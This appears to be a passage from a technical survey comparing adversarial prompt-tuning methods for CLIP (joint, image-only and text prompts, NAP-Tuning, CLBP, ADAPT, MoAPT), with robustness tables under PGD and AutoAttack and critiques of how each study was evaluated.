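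How joint prompts compare with image-only prompts also depends on the attack. In the ViT-B/16 tests by Zhang and colleagues, the joint method FAP scored 37.8% against 21.0% for image-only prompts under PGD, but 16.1% against 16.4% under AutoAttack. The advantage of joint over image-only prompts is therefore less certain than the advantage of either over text-only prompts.

### Depth and familiar images

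The ImageNet results help separate the effect of prompt depth from that of adding text prompts. In the 16-shot tests by Zhou and colleagues, AdvVP, which uses shallow tokens and a border, scored 12.8% robust accuracy and AdvVLP scored 22.1%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, trained both methods on ImageNet for five epochs and found a similar gap, 13.6% against 22.4%. AdvMaPLe and FAP scored 22.4% and 22.3%. But when Luo and colleagues gave the image-only prompt deep tokens, the gap shrank to 27.0% against 27.5%. The architectures and token counts differ, but most of AdvVP's deficit on ImageNet seems to come from its design rather than the lack of a text prompt.

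Learned text may even do harm when the test images look different from the training images. Luo and colleagues trained prompts on ImageNet and attacked them on four variants of it, again with ViT-B/16:

| Test images | Image only, robust (%) | Both, robust (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 19.9 | 20.2 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 31.2 | 26.2 |
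| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 18.9 | 15.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be hard) | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Image-only prompts do better on three of the four datasets, and on the same three with ViT-L/14. Learned text vectors may have adapted to details of the training photographs, whereas a hand-written prompt such as "a photo of a dog" still fits a drawing of a dog reasonably well. With distillation, the joint prompts recover to 31.5% on ImageNet-R and 19.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, so a better training loss seems to prevent most of the drop.

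### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would compare four versions of CLIP built on the same encoder, with learned prompts on the text side, the image side, both or neither. The text-only version needs deep prompts, which none of these studies gave it. All the trained versions should have the same loss, training images, training attack and number of updates. Each needs its own learning rate, chosen on separate validation images, because a rate that suits one design can make another collapse.

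Controlling for prompt size requires two joint versions. One would keep the full number of tokens on each side, to measure what a text prompt adds to an existing image prompt. The other would use half as many on each side, to test whether a fixed number of tokens works better on one side or split between both. Coupled prompts would also need a control for the trained projection.

The attacker should have access to gradients through every prompt, and the evaluation should use AutoAttack as well as PGD. It should also use several random seeds and report the number of collapsed runs separately, since a single collapse can move an 11-dataset average by more than the 4-point difference between image-only and joint prompts. Running the whole set on both a standard and a robust encoder, at 1/255 and 4/255, would also show whether CAPT's lead at the larger budget comes from its image prompts or its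 loss.

An experiment that needs less compute could start from existing trained joint prompts. Keeping the image prompts and replacing the learned text with hand-written sentences would show how much robustness depends on the learned text. Training a new text prompt with the image prompts frozen would show whether the two sides had to be trained together.

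## Prompts that depend on the image and added correction networks

The prompts compared so far are fixed after training, while the attacker fits a new perturbation to each image. Two newer systems adapt to each image. NAP-Tuning adds small networks that correct the tokens inside both encoders, and Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting (CLBP) adjusts its prompts to the image and averages over random views of it. Both are reported to be far more robust than FAP, but CLBP loses much of its robustness when the attacker takes the random views into account.

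### The capacity argument

Fixed prompts act on an attacked token by mixing in a weighted average of their value vectors. When a layer has two learned prompts, as in FAP, that average lies on the line segment between two fixed points. The image determines where on the segment the average falls and how much of it is mixed in, but the endpoints are the same for every image.

Suppose an attack shifts one token by $d$ and a second by $-d$. Adding the fixed vector $-d$ repairs the first token but doubles the damage to the second. A network that takes each token as input could output $-d$ for the first and $+d$ for the second. But if the attack has made the two tokens identical, no such network can restore both, because it will output the same correction for each.

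*TAME* similarly argues that a single prompt offers only one direction of correction, and replaces it with a bank of prompts. A small routing network computes the mixing weights from the image's tokens. The full method also optimises the prompts afresh on each test image. With ViT-B/16, the mixture alone raised average robust accuracy under PGD from 22.7% to 25.7% compared with independent joint prompts, but lowered it under AutoAttack from 17.2% to 10.8%. So dependence on the image isn't enough by itself, and because the mixing weights also depend on the attacked pixels, an attacker can target them too.

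### NAP-Tuning's correction networks

Zhang and colleagues put a network they call a TokenRefiner in front of each transformer layer. It corrects every token separately, before the layer's attention combines the tokens with the prompts:

$$\tilde h^{(l-1)} = h^{(l-1)} + r\left(h^{(l-1)}\right), \qquad h^{(l)} = \mathrm{Layer}^{(l)}\left(\left[P^{(l)},\, \tilde h^{(l-1)}\right]\right)$$

Here $h^{(l-1)}$ is the set of tokens from the previous layer, $P^{(l)}$ is the set of prompts for the current layer, and $r$ is a two-layer network. If an attack has moved a token by $\Delta$, ideally $r(h) \approx -\Delta$. For a token that needs no correction, $r$ can output zero. The default set-up covers all 12 layers of both encoders, with separate parameters for images and text.

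Training uses 16 images per class and the loss

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha(t)\, L_{\text{adv}}$$

where both terms are cross-entropies with the true label. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0.03 to almost 5 over 90 epochs, so the system learns the task on normal images before it has to resist attacks. That order also rescued the stalled DTD run that Zhou and colleagues described.

A refiner can lower this loss with any change that leads to the right label, even if it doesn't restore the original token. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the process "feature purification". Purification can't explain the text-side refiners, because the attacker changes only the image. The text-side refiners can adapt the class vectors, which fits the earlier finding that the image-side networks provide most of the robustness.

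The size of the refiners depends on the width of their hidden layer, which Zhang and colleagues don't state. If each layer has its own refiner and the hidden layer is as wide as a token, the weights number

$$12 \times 2 \times 768^2 + 12 \times 2 \times 512^2 \approx 20.4 \text{ million}$$

With a hidden width of 64, the total would be about 2 million, which is still 85 times the 23,040 values in AdvVLP's joint prompts.

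### What the refiners add

Zhang and colleagues tested refiners of different depths, including none:

| Refiner | ImageNet natural (%) | ImageNet robust (%) | Flowers102 natural (%) | Flowers102 robust (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.6 | 1.9 | 25.8 | 15.1 |
| Two layers | 54.4 | 28.0 | 96.1 | 86.6 |

Adding more layers made little further difference. The first row is a failed run, since CLIP without any training classifies 66.7% of normal ImageNet images correctly. As with the joint prompts described earlier, the prompts did not converge without refiners. The ablation therefore shows that refiners make this training recipe work, but it overstates how much they improve prompts that have trained properly. In the main comparison, independent joint prompts without refiners reached 21.8% robust accuracy on ImageNet under PGD, and FAP reached 75.3% on Flowers102. The gains over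 those results are about 6 and 11 points.

NAP-Tuning's main results are averages over 11 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255. It scored 48.9% with ViT-B/16 and 44.0% with ViT-B/32, compared with 16.6% and 12.7% for the strongest baselines.

The lead is much smaller under PGD. With ViT-B/16, NAP-Tuning reached about 50%, compared with 40.7% for the distillation method APD and 37.8% for FAP. Most of the headline gain therefore comes from the baselines' large losses under AutoAttack. FAP dropped 22 points from PGD to AutoAttack, while NAP-Tuning with ViT-B/32 dropped only about one. In *TAME*, FAP dropped only 6 points, but it had been trained only on ImageNet.

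Natural accuracy with ViT-B/16 averaged 73.5%, up from 65.3% for CLIP without training, but the change varied widely by dataset. Accuracy rose from 24.7% to 56.3% on FGVCAircraft and fell from 85.8% to 60.6% on Food101.

Two other experiments are relevant to the capacity argument. Robust accuracy on Flowers102 stayed between 85.2% and 86.7% as the number of prompt vectors rose from 1 to 16, so extra fixed vectors add almost nothing once the refiners are present. The refiners also need data. With one image per class, average natural accuracy was 40.6%, about 25 points below CLIP without further training, and robust accuracy was 14.1%.

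These methods may also overfit their training data. When *TAME* trained NAP-Tuning on ImageNet, NAP-Tuning scored 24.9% there under AutoAttack, compared with 17.2% for independent joint prompts. Over all 11 datasets, NAP-Tuning did worse than independent joint prompts, scoring 15.1% compared with 17.2%.

### Attacks on NAP-Tuning

NAP-Tuning always gives the same output for the same image, so an attacker has no random views to average over. An attack's strength depends instead on whether it differentiates through the refiners. The training attack does, since Zhang and colleagues define it on the whole model. They describe the test attacker as having access to both encoders and the text prompt, but do not mention the refiners.

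The results suggest that the test attack works properly. On Flowers102, a model trained at 1/255 kept 86.5% accuracy at that budget, 17.1% at 4/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. Accuracy would probably not have fallen so close to zero if the attack had relied on uninformative gradients. A black-box attack, made without access to the model, left accuracy at 76.5% at 8/255, so access to the gradients makes the attack much stronger, as it should if the attack works.

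NAP-Tuning looks worse under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which targets the margin between the true class and its strongest rival. In *TAME*, the ImageNet-trained version kept only 3.4% average accuracy, compared with 11.7% for FAP. *TAME* used a software library's default settings for this attack, which penalise the total size of the change and set no limit per pixel, so these figures can't be compared with results at 1/255. FAP's lead still counts against NAP-Tuning because both faced the same attack.

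### One pass of CLBP

CLBP uses two trained adapters, one that turns class vectors into image prompts and one that turns an image embedding into a change to the text prompt. Liu and colleagues run them in a loop between the frozen encoders. One pass goes as follows:

1. The text encoder embeds "a photo of a {class}" for every class. Liu and colleagues call these fixed vectors, $W^{(0)}$, the semantic anchor.
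2. The text-to-image adapter $\Phi$ turns $W^{(0)}$ into image prompts, and the image encoder produces the embedding $z^{(0)}$.
3. The image-to-text adapter $\Theta$ turns $z^{(0)}$ into a shift of the learned vectors in the text prompt. The text encoder then computes new class vectors, $W^{(1)}$.
4. $\Phi$ turns $W^{(1)}$ into new image prompts, and the image encoder processes the image again to give $z^{(1)}$.
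5. CLBP classifies the image by comparing $z^{(1)}$ with $W^{(1)}$.

The image prompts in step 2 depend only on the class names, so they are the same for every image in a dataset. The image prompts in step 4 can vary between images because $W^{(1)}$ depends on the image.

CLBP repeats this for 32 randomly augmented views of the image and averages the scores, giving more weight to views whose embeddings resemble those of the others. Each image requires 64 runs of the image encoder, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the text encoder must process 32,000 new sentences per image. With a fixed text prompt, it processes 1,000 sentences once for the whole dataset. On DTD, which has only 47 classes, CLBP takes 0.227 seconds per image.

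Training updates the adapters and the learned text vectors with the loss

$$L = -\log \tilde p_y + \left[\max_{c \ne y} \tilde \ell_c - \tilde \ell_y + 1\right]_+ + \mathrm{KL}\left(p_T\,\|\,\tilde p_T\right)$$

where $\tilde \ell$ are the averaged scores for the attacked image, and $p_T$ and $\tilde p_T$ are the predictions for the normal and attacked images, softened by a temperature of 2. The middle term is zero once the true class leads by at least 1, or 0.01 in cosine similarity. If the true class scores 25 and a rival 27, the term is 3. The KL term treats the normal prediction as a fixed target. On DTD, cross-entropy alone gave 53.55% robust accuracy, adding the margin term gave 57.10%, and all three terms gave 57.57%.

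After training on ImageNet, CLBP had 65.96% natural accuracy on that dataset and 58.42% robust accuracy under 10-step PGD at 1/255, compared with 59.69% and 1.15% for undefended CLIP. Its robust accuracy averaged 52.77% across ten datasets, including ImageNet, compared with 49.71% for SCC, a defence that uses 32 views but no training.

Liu and colleagues trained CLBP on 16 images per class from each of 11 datasets. Its robust accuracy under PGD-100 averaged 65.08%, compared with 34.61% for FAP. With one image per class, CLBP still reached 41.13%. When trained on half the classes, it reached 72.38% on those classes and 54.92% on the others.

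### Which half of the loop does the work

Liu and colleagues tracked attacked DTD images through the loop. The distance is between the image embedding and the point where the loop settles.

| Passes | Distance of the image embedding | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0000019 | 38.5 |
| 1 | 0.0000009 | 54.5 |
| 2 | 0.0000009 | 54.5 |

The image embedding barely moved, so the 16-point gain must come from the new class vectors. Before the first pass, the class scores were 36.7 away from their final values. Since CLIP scales its scores by 100, the class vectors must have moved by at least 0.37 in total. Feeding such different text into $\Phi$ changed the image embedding by less than three millionths, so the second run of the image encoder has almost no effect, and the image prompts could be fixed with little change in the result.

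The gain doesn't prove that the text has to depend on the image, either. CLBP uses hand-written sentences before the first pass, and learned text vectors plus a shift for each image afterwards. Learned text that is the same for all images might account for much of the improvement. Replacing each shift with the average shift over the training images would test this.

The component ablation, under PGD-100 at 1/255 with 16 images per class, also favours the text half:

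| Components | DTD natural (%) | DTD robust (%) | Caltech101 natural (%) | Caltech101 robust (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither adapter | 42.44 | 35.58 | 90.99 | 84.46 |
| Text-to-image only | 46.04 | 39.78 | 92.66 | 88.64 |
| Image-to-text only | 54.61 | 50.18 | 94.24 | 90.43 |
| Both, with anchor, no loop | 61.46 | 56.68 | 94.52 | 91.16 |
| Full CLBP | 62.88 | 57.57 | 95.70 | 92.01 |

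On DTD, the image-to-text adapter alone adds 14.6 points of robust accuracy, and the text-to-image adapter alone adds 4.2. Connecting the two adapters in a loop adds less than one point on either dataset.

The most striking result is in the first row, where the system has neither adapter but keeps 84.46% robust accuracy on Caltech101. An undefended ViT-B/32 kept 26.23% in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Averaging over views is the obvious explanation. In another test, on DTD at 4/255, the trained CLBP scored 10.26% with one view, 19.44% with two and 47.21% with four, and using more than four made almost no difference. Without the random views, the loop and its adapters provide little robustness at this budget.

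### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues treat one pass as a map $T_x$ from one image embedding to the next. Let $q$ be the largest factor by which the map can stretch the distance between two embeddings that the loop can reach. If $q < 1$, every pass brings embeddings closer together, and the Banach fixed-point theorem gives a single point $z^*$ where the loop settles:

$$\|z^{(k)} - z^*\| \le q^k\, \|z^{(0)} - z^*\|$$

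A second theorem limits how far an attack can move that point:

$$\|z^*(x+\delta) - z^*(x)\| \le \frac{L_x}{1-q}\,\|\delta\|$$

where $L_x$ measures how strongly the prompted image encoder reacts to changes in the pixels.

The theorems show that repeating the loop doesn't amplify an attack, but not that the loop repairs one. If the image encoder ignores its prompts entirely, then $q = 0$ and the loop settles at once on whatever embedding the attacked image produces. The second bound becomes $L_x\|\delta\|$, the sensitivity of the encoder by itself. CLBP's small embedding changes put it close to this case, and Liu and colleagues don't measure $L_x$.

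The measurements also fit the theorem poorly. Liu and colleagues estimate $q$ at about 0.0001, so the first pass should shrink the distance by a factor of about 10,000, but the distance only halves. Both distances are so small that they could be mostly rounding error in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If so, they aren't evidence for any rate of convergence.

### Attacks on CLBP's random views

Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with access to every component and describe how gradients pass through both adapters, both encoders and the averaging. Because the views are random, a gradient computed on one set is a noisy guide to what will fool another. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over several random draws at each step of the attack.

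Liu and colleagues ran this test on two datasets. The table compares these results with their main results for the 16-shot models and with those of FAP, which has fixed prompts and no random views. All results are under PGD-100 at 1/255.

| Method and attack | DTD robust (%) | Caltech101 robust (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLBP, main result | 57.57 | 92.01 |
| CLBP, one fresh draw per step | 22.93 | 68.64 |
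| CLBP, four draws averaged | 19.28 | 60.37 |
| FAP | 31.33 | 67.33 |

Against four averaged draws, CLBP is less robust than FAP on both datasets. Its fall from 57.57% to 19.28% on DTD is what misleading gradients would produce. Liu and colleagues conclude that CLBP's gain doesn't come from misleading gradients, because CLBP remains more robust than R-TPT, another test-time defence with random views. Most of the fall already appears in the one-draw test. Liu and colleagues specify that this test uses no fixed random seed, so the main attack may have used one and fitted its perturbations to views that the final prediction didn't use.

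The version trained on ImageNet holds up better. It kept 28.72% accuracy on DTD and 73.14% on Caltech101 against four draws, while FAP, also trained on ImageNet, kept 16.49% and 66.13% under 10-step PGD. Some of CLBP's advantage in that setting may therefore be real. Oddly, the ImageNet version is now more robust than the 16-shot one, which has much higher natural accuracy on DTD.

CLBP's robust accuracy also fell when the attack used eight restarts instead of one, by about 30 points on OxfordPets (to 54.9%) and about 20 points on DTD (to 37.8%). The attack succeeds if any restart does, and each restart may give the attacker a new random set of views as well as a new starting point.

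AutoAttack, usually the stronger test, was weaker here. Liu and colleagues used only its two gradient attacks and do not mention averaging over random draws. The ImageNet version scored 38.95% on DTD, the same as under 10-step PGD, and still scored 31.86% when the perturbation budget rose to 4/255. NAP-Tuning lost 69 points on Flowers102 over the same increase.

Accuracy was still falling as the number of draws rose from one to four, and Liu and colleagues didn't combine averaging with restarts, so even the lowest figures are probably too high. They report no EOT result for ImageNet, so the 58.42% there is an upper bound, and a better attack would probably lower it considerably.

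### Whether this is still prompt tuning

Both systems leave CLIP's weights frozen, but that alone doesn't make them prompt tuning, since any network added around CLIP could do the same. In the narrower sense used so far, prompt tuning trains only the added inputs. NAP-Tuning goes beyond that because its refiners rewrite the image's own tokens at every layer. They work much like adapters, small residual networks inserted into a frozen model as an alternative to tuning its weights. CLBP is harder to classify because it acts on the encoders only through prompts, but trained networks generate those prompts for each image, and its averaging over views is not a form of prompting.

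Other recent systems also stretch the term "prompt tuning". *Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack* (2026) presents its method as prompt tuning but adds a module that reconstructs image features in discrete form. *Learning Robust Vision-Language Models from Natural Latent Spaces* (Wang, Ding and Mahanti, 2025) combines prompt tuning with a filter that smooths the image. The boundary between prompt tuning and added networks was already unclear, since coupled prompts train a projection with hundreds of thousands of weights. But that projection can be discarded after training, while refiners and CLBP's adapters have to run on every image.

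The label matters mainly for choosing what to compare. NAP-Tuning's lead over FAP doesn't show that its prompts are better. A fairer comparison would be with an adapter of the same size, or light tuning of the weights, trained on the same images. Zhang and colleagues compare NAP-Tuning with weight tuning by TeCoA, and report average natural accuracies of 69.1% for NAP-Tuning and 36.8% for TeCoA. However, the TeCoA figure is close to the 34.0% that Liu and colleagues measured on ten of the same datasets for an encoder tuned only on ImageNet. If Zhang and colleagues used such an encoder, NAP-Tuning was trained on every test dataset and TeCoA on only one. For CLBP, the natural control is FAP's fixed prompts with the same 32-view averaging, with both systems tested against an attacker who averages over the views.

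## Robustness on new classes, new datasets and under stronger attacks

Prompts are much less robust on classes they weren't trained on, and text-only prompts can do worse on those classes than hand-written text. The joint-prompt designs also differ less on a new dataset or under AutoAttack.

### From base classes to new classes

Zhou and colleagues trained prompts on half of each dataset's classes, using 16 images per class. They then attacked images from both halves with PGD-100 at 1/255. The table gives averages over 11 datasets, using the standard ViT-B/32.

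| Method | Side | Base natural (%) | Base robust (%) | New natural (%) | New robust (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvVP | image | 31.68 | 14.43 | 30.39 | 13.36 |
| AdvVLP | both | 58.95 | 32.37 | 46.92 | 21.61 |
| AdvMaPLe | both | 60.38 | 30.69 | 46.18 | 20.25 |
| FAP | both | 70.52 | 38.05 | 49.58 | 21.86 |

FAP's robust accuracy is 5.7 points above AdvVLP's on base classes but only 0.25 points above it on new classes. The standard deviations on new classes are 2.57 points for FAP and 3.86 for AdvVLP, so the difference there is too small to show that either method is better. AdvVP's robust accuracy hardly falls from base to new classes, but only because so many of its runs had already collapsed on the base classes.

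With hand-written text and a robust encoder, Chen and colleagues measured slightly higher robust accuracy on new classes than on base classes, at both 1/255 and 4/255. The new classes are therefore not harder in themselves, and the fall in robust accuracy must come from what the prompts learn.

Most of FAP's fall in robust accuracy on new classes comes from recognising fewer normal images. If natural accuracy alone had dropped to its new-class level, robust accuracy would be about 27%. The rest of the fall comes from a drop in the share of correct answers that survive the attack, from 54% to 44%.

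The size of the fall varies a lot by dataset, as a breakdown reprinted by Liu and colleagues shows. FAP goes from 65.5% to 18.1% on Flowers102 and from 51.8% to 13.4% on EuroSAT, but only from 27.6% to 24.2% on Food101 and from 34.6% to 30.8% on SUN397. Training had raised natural accuracy on the base classes of Flowers102 and EuroSAT far above CLIP's usual level, and had done little for Food101 and SUN397. Prompts that learn a lot about particular classes seem to have the most to lose on others. (Caltech101 doesn't fit this pattern, since FAP falls there from 74.2% to 50.0% although CLIP already knew the base classes well.)

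### Overfitting to the training classes

Yang and colleagues had already attributed poor generalisation to overfitting on small sets of attacked images, and used a frozen CLIP to counter the overfitting. ADAPT, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, starts from a more specific observation. They tracked the loss of a text prompt during adversarial training on Caltech101, with a robust ViT-B/32 at 4/255. As training went on, the loss on attacked test images stayed stable for base classes but rose for new classes, where it also moved further from the loss on normal images.

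They call this "robust generalization overfitting". In ordinary robust overfitting, a network gets worse on attacked test images of the classes it trained on. That did not happen here. A gap between base and new classes varied in size but appeared at every learning rate they tried from 0.001 to 0.004 and every training length from 50 to 200 epochs.

Their explanation is that the prompt learns shortcuts, which are features that resist the attack on the training classes but are meaningless for other classes. A toy example shows why adversarial training might lead the prompt to learn them. Each image has two features. In the base classes, birds centre on (1.5, 3) and non-birds on (−1.5, −3). In the new classes, the first feature keeps its meaning but the second reverses, so birds centre on (1.5, −3) and non-birds on (−1.5, 3).

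Take a linear classifier whose weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and an attacker who can move each feature by $\epsilon$. The margin left at the centre of a class is

$$1.5\,w_1 + 3\,w_2 - \epsilon \;\;\text{(base)}, \qquad 1.5\,w_1 - 3\,w_2 - \epsilon \;\;\text{(new)}$$

Putting all the weight on the second feature, the shortcut, gives the largest base margin, $3-\epsilon$, but misclassifies every example from the new classes. Putting it all on the first gives $1.5-\epsilon$ on both base and new classes. A stronger training attack doesn't help, because it lowers every classifier's margin equally and the shortcut still gives the largest base margin. The example is harsher than most real cases because the shortcut reverses on the new classes. If it only stopped being informative, the classifier would be guessing.

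### Decoy prompts

ADAPT trains extra prompts to pick up the shortcuts, so that the prompt it keeps can avoid them. The basic version prompts only the text side. A second version, ADAPT-M, prompts both sides and computes the text prompts from the image prompts, as FAP does. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Attack a batch of images using the current target prompt, which is the one that ADAPT will keep.
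2. Pick a decoy prompt at random from a small pool. Update it to classify the attacked images correctly while moving its class vectors away from those of hand-written text.
3. Update the target prompt to classify the same images correctly, stay close to hand-written text and stay at right angles to the decoy.

With $w_c$ for the target prompt's vector for class $c$, $w_c^{H}$ for the hand-written one, and $\bar w$ and $\bar w^{d}$ for the averages over classes of the target and decoy vectors, the target's loss is

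$$L = -\log \tilde p_y + \beta \sum_c \|w_c - w_c^{H}\|_1 + \lambda \cos^2(\bar w, \bar w^{d})$$

The pool has two decoys in ADAPT and four in ADAPT-M. Nothing uses them after training, so they add no work at test time.

Without the last term, the decoys can't influence the target prompt. The ablation that removes it therefore amounts to ordinary text prompt tuning (APT) anchored to hand-written text. This makes it possible to separate the anchor from the decoys, again at 4/255 and averaged over 11 datasets:

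| Text prompt | New natural (%) | New robust (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APT | 30.13 | 10.96 |
| With the anchor only | 37.52 | 13.16 |
| With the decoys only | 34.14 | 12.54 |
| With both (ADAPT) | 38.98 | 15.65 |

The anchor provides most of the gain in natural accuracy. Adding the decoys to the anchor improves robustness by another 2.5 points. Robust accuracy on base classes stays between 27.4% and 27.6% in all four versions, so neither term noticeably reduces it.

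It is less clear why the decoys help. CLIP chooses between two classes by the difference between their vectors, so any component that all the vectors share cancels out. The right-angle term acts on the average vector, so it doesn't directly remove a shortcut that CLIP uses to tell one class from another.

The theoretical guarantee doesn't settle the matter either. Chen and colleagues split an image's embedding into a meaningful part and a shortcut part of length at most $B$, and assume that the hand-written vectors have no shortcut part. The target prompt then classifies an image correctly, whatever its shortcut part, if

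$$\gamma > 2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}} + 2B\,\varepsilon_U$$

Here $\gamma$ is the image's margin under hand-written text, $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$ is the largest distance between a target vector and its hand-written counterpart, and $\varepsilon_U$ is the largest shortcut component in a target vector. Under these assumptions $\varepsilon_U$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$, because any shortcut component is part of that distance, so staying close to hand-written text would be enough for the guarantee. The guarantee covers only images that are already classified correctly with hand-written text, so it limits how much a prompt can lose on new classes but does not ensure any improvement.

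An experiment on DTD partly supports the split. Chen and colleagues trained a projection to extract the part of each image embedding that helps on base classes under attack. With hand-written text, this part reached 15.7% robust accuracy on base classes and 10.7% on new ones, while the remainder reached 9.8% and 15.0%. However, the whole embedding reached 18.5% on new classes, more than the remainder alone, so the extracted part must contain information that carries over to new classes as well as shortcuts.

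### Trained prompts against hand-written text

A prompt for unfamiliar classes should at least beat the hand-written text it replaces. These are the robust accuracies on new classes, all with robust encoders and 16 images per base class:

| Encoder and budget | Hand-written | APT (text) | ADAPT (text) | FAP (both) | ADAPT-M (both) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 41.64 | 31.68 | 38.03 | 43.34 | 45.89 |
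| ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 16.14 | 10.96 | 15.65 | 16.17 | 17.76 |
| ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 40.04 | 32.47 | 38.01 | 38.78 | 40.83 |
| ViT-B/32 trained with FARE, 4/255 | 20.95 | 13.49 | 20.31 | 22.35 | 25.74 |

On new classes, APT is 5 to 10 points worse than hand-written text in every row. ADAPT recovers most but not all of that loss, and only ADAPT-M beats hand-written text in every row. At 4/255 with ViT-B/32, ADAPT-M's gain is 1.6 points, compared with 13.9 on base classes. EuroSAT inflates ADAPT's lead over APT. On its five new classes, APT scores 5.3% and ADAPT scores 26.6%, where guessing would score 20%. This difference accounts for about two-fifths of ADAPT's average gain over APT.

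Joint prompts look better than text prompts here for a different reason than with a standard encoder. At 4/255, FAP leads APT by 0.6 points on base classes but by 5.2 on new ones. Image prompts may transfer better to new classes because they change how the encoder processes pixels rather than what a class name means. But APT was trained for up to 200 epochs on most datasets, and FAP for ten. If overfitting grows during training, as Chen and colleagues found, some of the gap could come from training APT for too long. Stopping APT early would be an easy way to test this.

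The gains are even smaller under AutoAttack, which Chen and colleagues ran on the new classes of ten datasets at 4/255. They appear to have calculated their published averages by dividing the sum over ten datasets by 11, so the figures here are multiplied by 1.1 to correct for this.

| Method | New robust, PGD-100 (%) | New robust, AutoAttack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written text | 16.4 | 14.5 |
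| APT | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| ADAPT | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| FAP | 16.5 | 13.4 |
| ADAPT-M | 18.1 | 15.2 |

FAP drops below hand-written text prompts, while ADAPT-M stays 0.7 points ahead of them. Nearly all of the robustness on new classes at this budget comes from the encoder.

Chen and colleagues also designed an attack that uses the decoys. It picks the three wrong classes that compete most strongly under the target prompt and best match the decoys' shortcuts, pushes the image towards each, and keeps the most damaging result. ADAPT's robust accuracy fell from 27.5% to 23.6% on base classes and from 15.7% to 13.7% on new ones. Since the tested model contains no decoys, the drop may come just from targeting specific classes. Choosing the three classes by the target prompt alone would show whether the decoys help the attack.

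### Mixing several text prompts

MoAPT (also called AMPT), the 2025 method from Zhao and colleagues, addresses overfitting by training several text prompts. It leaves the image side unprompted. Each of up to eight prompts produces its own vector for every class, and a small network called a router looks at the image's embedding and decides how to weight them:

$$w_c(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x)\, w_c^{(k)}$$

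The weights $r_k$ add up to 1. If they were the same for every image, the sum would be one fixed set of class vectors, as with any text prompt. The router lets the class vectors vary with the image, but it does not undo the attacker's change to the image embedding.

Several short prompts train better than one long one. On five datasets, four prompts of 16 vectors beat a single prompt of 64 by 4.3 points of robust accuracy, with the same number of trained values. The router matters less, since on Caltech101 with 16 images per class, one prompt reached 56.75%, an equally weighted mixture 59.19%, and the mixture with a router 60.12%.

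The averages over 11 datasets, with a robust ViT-B/32 at 4/255, show smaller gains:

| Method (text only) | Images | Natural (%) | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APT | 16 per class | 51.06 | 20.26 | 15.67 |
| MoAPT | 16 per class | 51.84 | 20.94 | 16.54 |
| APT | all | 54.88 | 23.69 | 19.58 |
| MoAPT | all | 56.62 | 25.85 | 21.16 |

The 2.2-point gain under PGD with all the images is probably too high, because APT's reported accuracy on EuroSAT is lower under PGD (24.5%) than under AutoAttack (29.8%), which should be the stronger attack. If APT's true accuracy under PGD is at least 29.8%, the average gain is at most 1.7 points. When every class has its own vectors, the gain is only 0.3 points.

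To test transfer, Zhao and colleagues trained prompts on Caltech101 and measured accuracy under attack on nine other datasets. MoAPT averaged 4.9% robust accuracy under PGD, and APT averaged 3.4%. Most of that difference comes from EuroSAT, where MoAPT has 11.4% natural and 10.7% robust accuracy, about what a model would get by always predicting the same class. Hand-written text prompts average 6.7% robust accuracy on the same nine datasets, so both trained prompts made the encoder less robust on unfamiliar data.

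### Transfer from ImageNet and its cost

ImageNet is a better source for transfer than Caltech101 because it has a thousand varied classes. Zhou and colleagues trained prompts on ImageNet, starting from the standard encoder, and averaged the results over other datasets. Training times are for one GPU.

| Method | ImageNet images used | Days | Natural (%) | Robust, PGD-100 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
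| AdvVP, small | 1.25% | 0.65 | 41.96 | 12.97 |
| AdvVP, large | 100% | 49.9 | 46.58 | 25.21 |
| FAP | 1.25% | 0.71 | 48.18 | 25.06 |

FAP matches the large AdvVP visual prompt in a seventieth of the training time. The small AdvVP prompt was just as fast to train but only half as robust. The two AdvVP runs differed in both the number of training images and the size of the prompt. Nobody trained the large prompt on the small sample, so it remains an assumption that the large prompt needs the full dataset.

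This efficiency doesn't seem to come from FAP's loss. In 2026, Liu and colleagues retrained the older methods under one protocol, with five epochs on ImageNet and two-step PGD at 1/255, and tested them with 10-step PGD, also at 1/255.

| Method | ImageNet natural (%) | ImageNet robust (%) | Ten datasets, natural (%) | Ten datasets, robust (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvVP | 47.93 | 13.62 | 44.71 | 15.62 |
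| AdvVLP | 52.99 | 22.38 | 48.15 | 24.15 |
| AdvMaPLe | 53.04 | 22.40 | 48.10 | 24.37 |
| FAP | 55.15 | 22.33 | 48.90 | 23.96 |

The three joint methods have robust accuracies within 0.1 points of one another on ImageNet and within about 0.4 points on the average. FAP's natural accuracy on ImageNet is about two points higher. The good result from few images therefore comes from the deep joint prompts, and training them with the plain TeCoA loss gives just as much robustness.

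Switching to ViT-B/16, whose patches are half as wide, didn't help either, and FAP averaged 23.2% with it. This kind of training helps even less with a robust encoder, which has already been trained on all of ImageNet. In ADAPT's tests at 4/255, hand-written text averaged 10.9% on the ten other datasets, and the four trained methods scored between 11.7% and 12.1%.

With a robust encoder, text prompts are the fastest to train. On half of ImageNet's classes, APT took 5.8 hours and 11 gigabytes of memory, while ADAPT took 9.7 hours and 27 gigabytes. FAP took 11.2 hours and ADAPT-M took 13.8, although both run for fewer epochs than the text methods. ADAPT's extra memory mostly stores the text encoder's calculations for the decoy, so ADAPT needs much less of it on datasets with few classes. At test time, all four methods take under two milliseconds per image.

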